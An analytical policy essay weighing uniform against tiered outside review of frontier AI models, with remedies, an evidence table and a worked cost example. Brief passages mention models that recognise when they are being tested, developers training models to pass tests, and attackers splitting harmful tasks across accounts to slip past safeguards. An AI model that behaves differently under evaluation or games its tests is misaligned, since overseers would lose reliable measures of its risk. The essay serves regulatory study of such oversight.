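Under tiered obligations, rating a model too low is harder to detect than rating it too high. If a developer puts a harmless model in the top tier, reviewers examine it and correct the mistake, which takes a few weeks. If the developer puts a dangerous model in a low tier, nobody reviews it, and the mistake may stay hidden until someone gets hurt. A regulator could find that every model reviewed over five years belonged in its tier and conclude that the tiers worked, even though reviewers would never have seen any models rated too low.

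A developer can underrate a model unintentionally. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have in later use. Developers can also have a motive to underrate a model. Limits on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates, according to Koessler and colleagues, and a limit on capability gives them a similar reason to test less thoroughly.

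Under a uniform duty, nobody has to estimate a model's risk before the review, but the duty applies only to developers within its scope. A start-up with a dangerous biology model but too little revenue to fall under the Illinois audit requirement would escape review, however high the model's test scores were.

### Four remedies

**A light check for every model.** An outside evaluator could spend about a week running a fixed set of private tests on each new model. The final EU code already requires lighter checks during development, but developers can run these themselves. The think tank interface wanted the code to require third-party assessment by default and exempt only developers that could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. The final code adopted a similar default but added the exemption for similar models.

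A light outside check would catch a developer's misreported scores and any abilities that show up in standard tests. It would probably miss the power-company attack, which takes specialists a month to bring out. It would work better if a full review could also be triggered by warning signs, such as a new set of tools or indications that the model recognises when someone is testing it.

Updates after release need checking too. Brundage and colleagues suggest that third parties do more automated measurement, and mention stampr-AI, an early project that checks whether the model behind an online service has changed.

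An outsider who assigns the tiers doesn't share the developer's motive to choose a low one, but still needs good information. The FAA had the final say over the 737 MAX and still relied on Boeing's mistaken classification of MCAS. An official who assigns tiers from the developer's test results would repeat the 30% error without knowing it.

In its first year, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a simpler approach by concentrating on systems likely to match or exceed the best existing ones in general capability. This approach doesn't require estimating how dangerous a system is, but it could miss a weaker model that is dangerous in one specialised area.

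An outsider also has to see every model. The US review leaves classification to the NSA's director, but developers can decline to take part. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the government's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not cover all frontier companies. The law firm Pillsbury says access under the June order comes with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property. These protections may persuade more developers to take part.

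A regulator could fully review a random sample of models in the lower tiers. Developers would not know in advance which models would be chosen, so careless or dishonest ratings might be exposed. Random audits would also help the regulator estimate how often models are placed in the wrong tier, which it cannot learn by reviewing only the models it already suspects.

Brundage and colleagues report that assessors already consider how much they will learn, as well as a system's expected risk, when choosing what to assess. But a lottery among a few dozen models a year would rarely pick a dangerous one, and a developer whose harmless model was delayed eight weeks could fairly complain.

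A tiered system could treat uncertainty as high risk. A developer would then get a full review unless it could show that its model belongs in a low tier, much as the FDA puts unfamiliar devices in its strictest class. The first draft of the EU's code would have based the depth of testing on both the added risk and the uncertainty about it. In the final code, Samwald and colleagues refer to the precautionary principle for risks that can't be fully assessed from the available data.

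This remedy gives developers a reason to test thoroughly, since good evidence could earn them a lighter review. It needs a clear definition of good evidence, or a developer could claim certainty after a weak test. Samwald and colleagues require tests to match the skill of the attackers in the scenario, which is a useful starting point. A regulator could treat any result from less skilled testers as uncertain. But the risks of most new frontier models are uncertain in some respect, so the rule could require a full review for almost all of them.

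### Evidence for judging proportionality

A regulator and a firm need different evidence about the same six factors, because the regulator has to justify the burden it imposes and the firm has to know what would reduce it.

| Factor | What the regulator needs to know | What the firm needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How the model could realistically cause harm, and to how many people | Which threats worry the regulator, at least in outline |
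| Uncertainty | Who tested the model, for how long and with what tools | Which further tests would settle the doubt |
| Novelty | What the model can do that people can't already get elsewhere | Which earlier assessments it can reuse |
| Reversibility | Whether people can download the model, and how quickly the firm could withdraw it | Whether a staged release would mean a lighter review |
| Safeguards | How often skilled attackers get past them | What failure rate is acceptable |
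| Cost of delay | Who loses from each week of waiting, and who gains protection | How long the review will last |

Severity is easiest to discuss for a specific event. Koessler and colleagues suggest limiting how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. Ziosi and colleagues describe a way to estimate such a change, in which researchers divide an attack into steps, estimate how it would go without AI, and then use test results to estimate AI's effect on the steps. Researchers have applied the method to nine types of cyber risk.

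For example, a gang might need to complete four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, so the attack would succeed about 6% of the time. If a model raises the chance to 80% for two of the steps, the attack would succeed 16% of the time. The regulator and the firm can then argue about a specific step instead of the word "dangerous". The figures may still be guesses, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are.

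Taking novelty into account can reduce a developer's burden as well as increase it. Samwald and colleagues say that developers need not repeat an assessment that still fits the model's risks. For example, a firm that has only improved its model's Spanish should not have to repeat last month's virology tests, unless using Spanish gets around the safeguards.

Most current triggers should give more weight to whether a release can be reversed. A firm cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so such a model may need a deeper review before release than one with the same test scores that runs only on the firm's servers. Samwald and colleagues list how a developer distributes a model among the sources of systemic risk, but in the EU code that choice does not by itself determine whether the developer needs outside testing.

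Brundage and colleagues describe a good precedent in which OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its risk assessment for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and showed them unpublished drafts that dealt particularly with retraining the model to make it more dangerous. But Brundage and colleagues also found that, as of January 2026, fast followers and developers of open-weight models, such as Meta, Mistral and xAI, took part in outside assessment less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic. Open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, could therefore have the least reliable outside review.

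Withdrawing a released model also does not undo the harm the model has already caused. For example, a contagious virus that someone made with the model's help will keep spreading.

Evidence about safeguards is hard to collect. Attackers can divide a harmful task into innocent-looking parts and spread them over several accounts. Testers need ordinary accounts to find out whether a company would notice, because special treatment would spoil the test. They may also have to break the company's terms of use, so they need legal protection. According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders have done little to assess whether safeguards are sufficient for a clearly defined threat.

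A firm can easily exaggerate the harm from a delay, because it is usually the one calculating it. A regulator should ask for details, such as which customers are waiting and whether they have an alternative. It should also count anyone who benefits from the delay, such as a hospital that uses the time to repair its network.

Each side may hold evidence that the other lacks. In the Fable 5 dispute, the officials had suspicions about China and Anthropic had results from its tests of other models. Neither side could properly judge whether a shutdown was proportionate without both.

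### A worked example

Suppose developers release 20 advanced models a year, and two of them are dangerous without stronger safeguards. A full outside review takes one team eight weeks, and a light review takes one week. To keep the sums simple, assume that a full review always identifies a dangerous model and that a light review never identifies one that was wrongly placed in a low tier.

A uniform rule that gives every model a full review costs 160 review-weeks a year and misses nothing.

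Under a tiered rule, the regulator first sorts the models using information it already has. On average, the regulator flags 80% of the dangerous models, or 1.6 a year, and 10% of the 18 harmless ones, or 1.8 a year. The 3.4 flagged models take 27.2 weeks to review and the other 16.6 take 16.6 weeks, for a total of 43.8 weeks. The rule misses 0.4 dangerous models a year, or one every two and a half years.

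Tiering saves 116.2 review-weeks a year but adds 0.4 misses. It is therefore the better option only if preventing a miss is worth less than 116.2 ÷ 0.4, or about 290 review-weeks. If the regulator has to use the light review to sort the models, the flagged ones go through both reviews and this threshold falls slightly, to 282.

If every model got only a light review, without sorting, the reviews would take 20 weeks in total and miss both dangerous models. Tiering takes 23.8 weeks more and catches 1.6 of them, which is worthwhile if avoiding a miss is worth more than about 15 review-weeks. By this measure, tiering is the best of the three options when avoiding a miss is worth between 15 and 290 review-weeks.

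The upper limit depends heavily on how accurate the sorting is:

| Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Review-weeks a year | Dangerous models missed a year | Uniform full review is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 39.6 | 1.0 | 120 review-weeks |
| 80% | 10% | 43.8 | 0.4 | 290 review-weeks |
| 80% | 30% | 69.0 | 0.4 | 228 review-weeks |
| 95% | 10% | 45.9 | 0.1 | 1,141 review-weeks |
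| 95% | 40% | 83.7 | 0.1 | 763 review-weeks |

Missing dangerous models weakens the case for tiering much more than flagging harmless ones does. A regulator could lower its threshold so that it caught 95% of the dangerous models but also flagged 40% of the harmless ones. Compared with the original sorting, this would take about 40 more review-weeks and prevent 0.3 misses a year, which is worthwhile if preventing one miss is worth more than 133 review-weeks.

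If an eight-week review costs $400,000, which is within Brundage and colleagues' range for an AAL-1 audit, each week of review costs $50,000 and the break-even point of 290 weeks equals about $14.5 million. Uniform full review would then be the better choice if a missed model had more than about a 1.5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage.

But this counts only the price of the reviews. If each week of waiting also costs developers and customers $1 million, the break-even point rises to about $305 million, or a 30% chance of the same disaster. The choice between the two rules may therefore depend more on the cost of delay than on the price of reviews. Developers can reduce the cost of delay by letting reviewers in early enough for part of the review to overlap with their own final tests.

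The example also assumes that someone acts on the findings. If developers fixed only half of the dangers reviewers found, full review of every model would prevent one dangerous release a year and tiering would prevent 0.8. The break-even point would double to 581 review-weeks. Requiring review for everyone is therefore harder to justify if developers can ignore the findings.

Now suppose reviewers can do only 100 weeks of work a year, enough to fully review 12.5 models under the uniform rule. If they take models in order of arrival and the rest launch without review, 0.75 dangerous models launch each year, nearly twice as many as under tiering. If unreviewed models have to wait instead, no dangerous models launch, but the queue grows by 7.5 models a year.

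Tiering uses 43.8 of the 100 weeks. The regulator could spend the remaining 56.2 on full reviews of about eight randomly chosen unflagged models, which would reduce misses from 0.4 to about 0.2 a year. These audits would find a dangerous model only about once every five years, so the regulator would learn slowly from them how accurate the tiers were.

Another way to use the same capacity is to treat uncertain models as high risk. If both dangerous models and nine of the harmless ones looked uncertain, reviewing those 11 fully and the rest lightly would take 97 weeks and miss neither dangerous model. One more uncertain model would raise the total to 104 weeks, and the queue would return.

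These results depend on invented error rates. No regulator has a record of how many dangerous AI models its tiers have missed, so a claim that tiering catches 80% or 95% of them would be a guess.

### Specific rules and open standards

Legal writers distinguish rules, which specify exactly what to do, from standards, which state an aim and leave people to work out how to meet it. A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive carefully is a standard. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*, but call standards "principles". Their example of a principle is that AI systems "should be safe and secure", while a rule might require tests for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol.

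Rules give developers more certainty than principles and are easier and cheaper to enforce, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt more easily and suit situations where the regulator does not yet know what developers should do.

Both uniform and tiered duties can be specific or vague. Illinois has a fairly specific uniform rule that every large developer must have a yearly audit. Under the White House accord, every signatory makes the vaguer promise of "robust" controls. Among tiered duties, IEC 61508 specifically calls for an independent organisation at SIL 4, while the EU's first draft set out a general principle that outside scrutiny should be proportional to the tier.

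Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mainly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how companies follow them, and urgently building up regulators' expertise. More specific rules would come later. They assume, among other things, that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that regulators have limited expertise, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest.

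On those assumptions, writing permanent tier boundaries into law now would be unwise. But the same assumptions count against a loose principle of proportionality, because someone still has to decide how much scrutiny is proportionate. If regulators lack expertise, developers will make most of those decisions, as they do under the EU code.

Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. OpenAI can employ lawyers to work out what "appropriate" means, but a company of 30 people probably can't. Anthropic's 18 days without Fable 5 suggest that even a large developer can suffer from an unclear standard. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

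### Predictability, gaming and equal treatment

Uniform duties based on revenue and compute are easier to plan for than tiers based on capability, because a developer may not know a model's capabilities until near the end of training. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect measures like these are often easier to administer and more predictable, which helps explain why lawmakers like them.

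But a predictable threshold can stop tracking how capable models are. Early AI rules relied on the computing power used in a model's initial training. Developers now also improve models through reinforcement learning and by using more computing power when the model answers, so a rule that counted only initial training would miss much of this progress. The Illinois law counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, but not for running the model.

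Planning can make tiers more predictable. The EU code requires each developer to estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. If developers made these estimates carefully, the AI Office could use them to arrange evaluators in advance, and developers would have fewer surprises.

Every threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Four tiers create three such thresholds, and a developer that controls the tests can easily stay in a lower tier by putting less effort into them. Revenue and compute are harder to hide, although a developer can train a dangerous model with compute below the threshold and avoid a uniform duty altogether. Brundage and colleagues recommend test environments that the developer can't watch or influence, partly so that it can't train a model to pass the tests. This would help under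 either kind of rule, especially where a test score determines the tier.

Auditors can cheat as well. A rule that brings in many new customers at once may encourage firms to "churn out" low-quality audits, in the words of Brundage and colleagues. The danger is greater with uniform duties because they create more demand. In the worked example, if the uniform eight-week reviews shrank to three weeks in practice, the records would still show 20 full reviews.

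Supporters of uniform duties can argue that these duties treat every company in scope alike. This is an important advantage when a government has political reasons to favour or punish a developer, as some people suspected in the Fable 5 case. Supporters of tiers can reply that treating a translation model and a pathogen model alike is unfair to both the translation company and the public. Both arguments are reasonable, but the argument for tiers fails if each developer defines its own.

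### Small firms and scarce evaluators

Small firms tend to suffer most from a uniform full review. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to manage even a basic audit might give up on launching a product. To limit the damage, they mention letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions. This "triaging" would help a small company with a plainly harmless model, but it is also a form of tiering, so it brings back the problem of judging a model before reviewing it.

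Tiering can be hard on a small firm too. If the biology start-up's model were placed in the top tier, the company would face the same eight-week review as OpenAI, with far less money to sustain it during the wait. Publicly funding the review would be better than granting an exemption.

The shortage of evaluators favours tiering for now. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK's institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Brundage and colleagues thought evaluators could probably cover most developers at the lower assurance levels, but could not immediately meet demand if every developer needed the highest.

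The supply of evaluators can grow, however. interface argues that requiring assessments by default gives new evaluation organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. In the example, tiering produces only 3.4 full reviews a year. A new laboratory could hardly hire specialists in biology, hacking and loss of control on the chance of winning one of them, whereas 20 guaranteed reviews would support a business. Tiering could therefore prolong the shortage, even though it needs fewer evaluators now.

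Defenders of uniform review can use this to answer the objection that there aren't enough reviewers, as long as they accept a few years of queues or thin reviews while the field grows. Their best reply to the cost objection is that a tiered rule depends on judging a model's danger correctly before anyone has examined it properly. If a missed model could contribute to a pandemic, the potential harm would far outweigh 290 review-weeks of work, and saving a few million dollars a year on reviews would be a poor reason to accept that risk.

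Defenders of tiering can reply that a duty for everyone has to be light enough for the safest company in scope. The Illinois audit, for example, has to be tolerable for a company that makes a translation model, so the same law requires no more of a company whose model could help someone make a pathogen. Nobody would support requiring the FDA's permission to sell an elastic bandage, but the agency can insist on clinical trials for heart valves because it doesn't require them of bandage makers.
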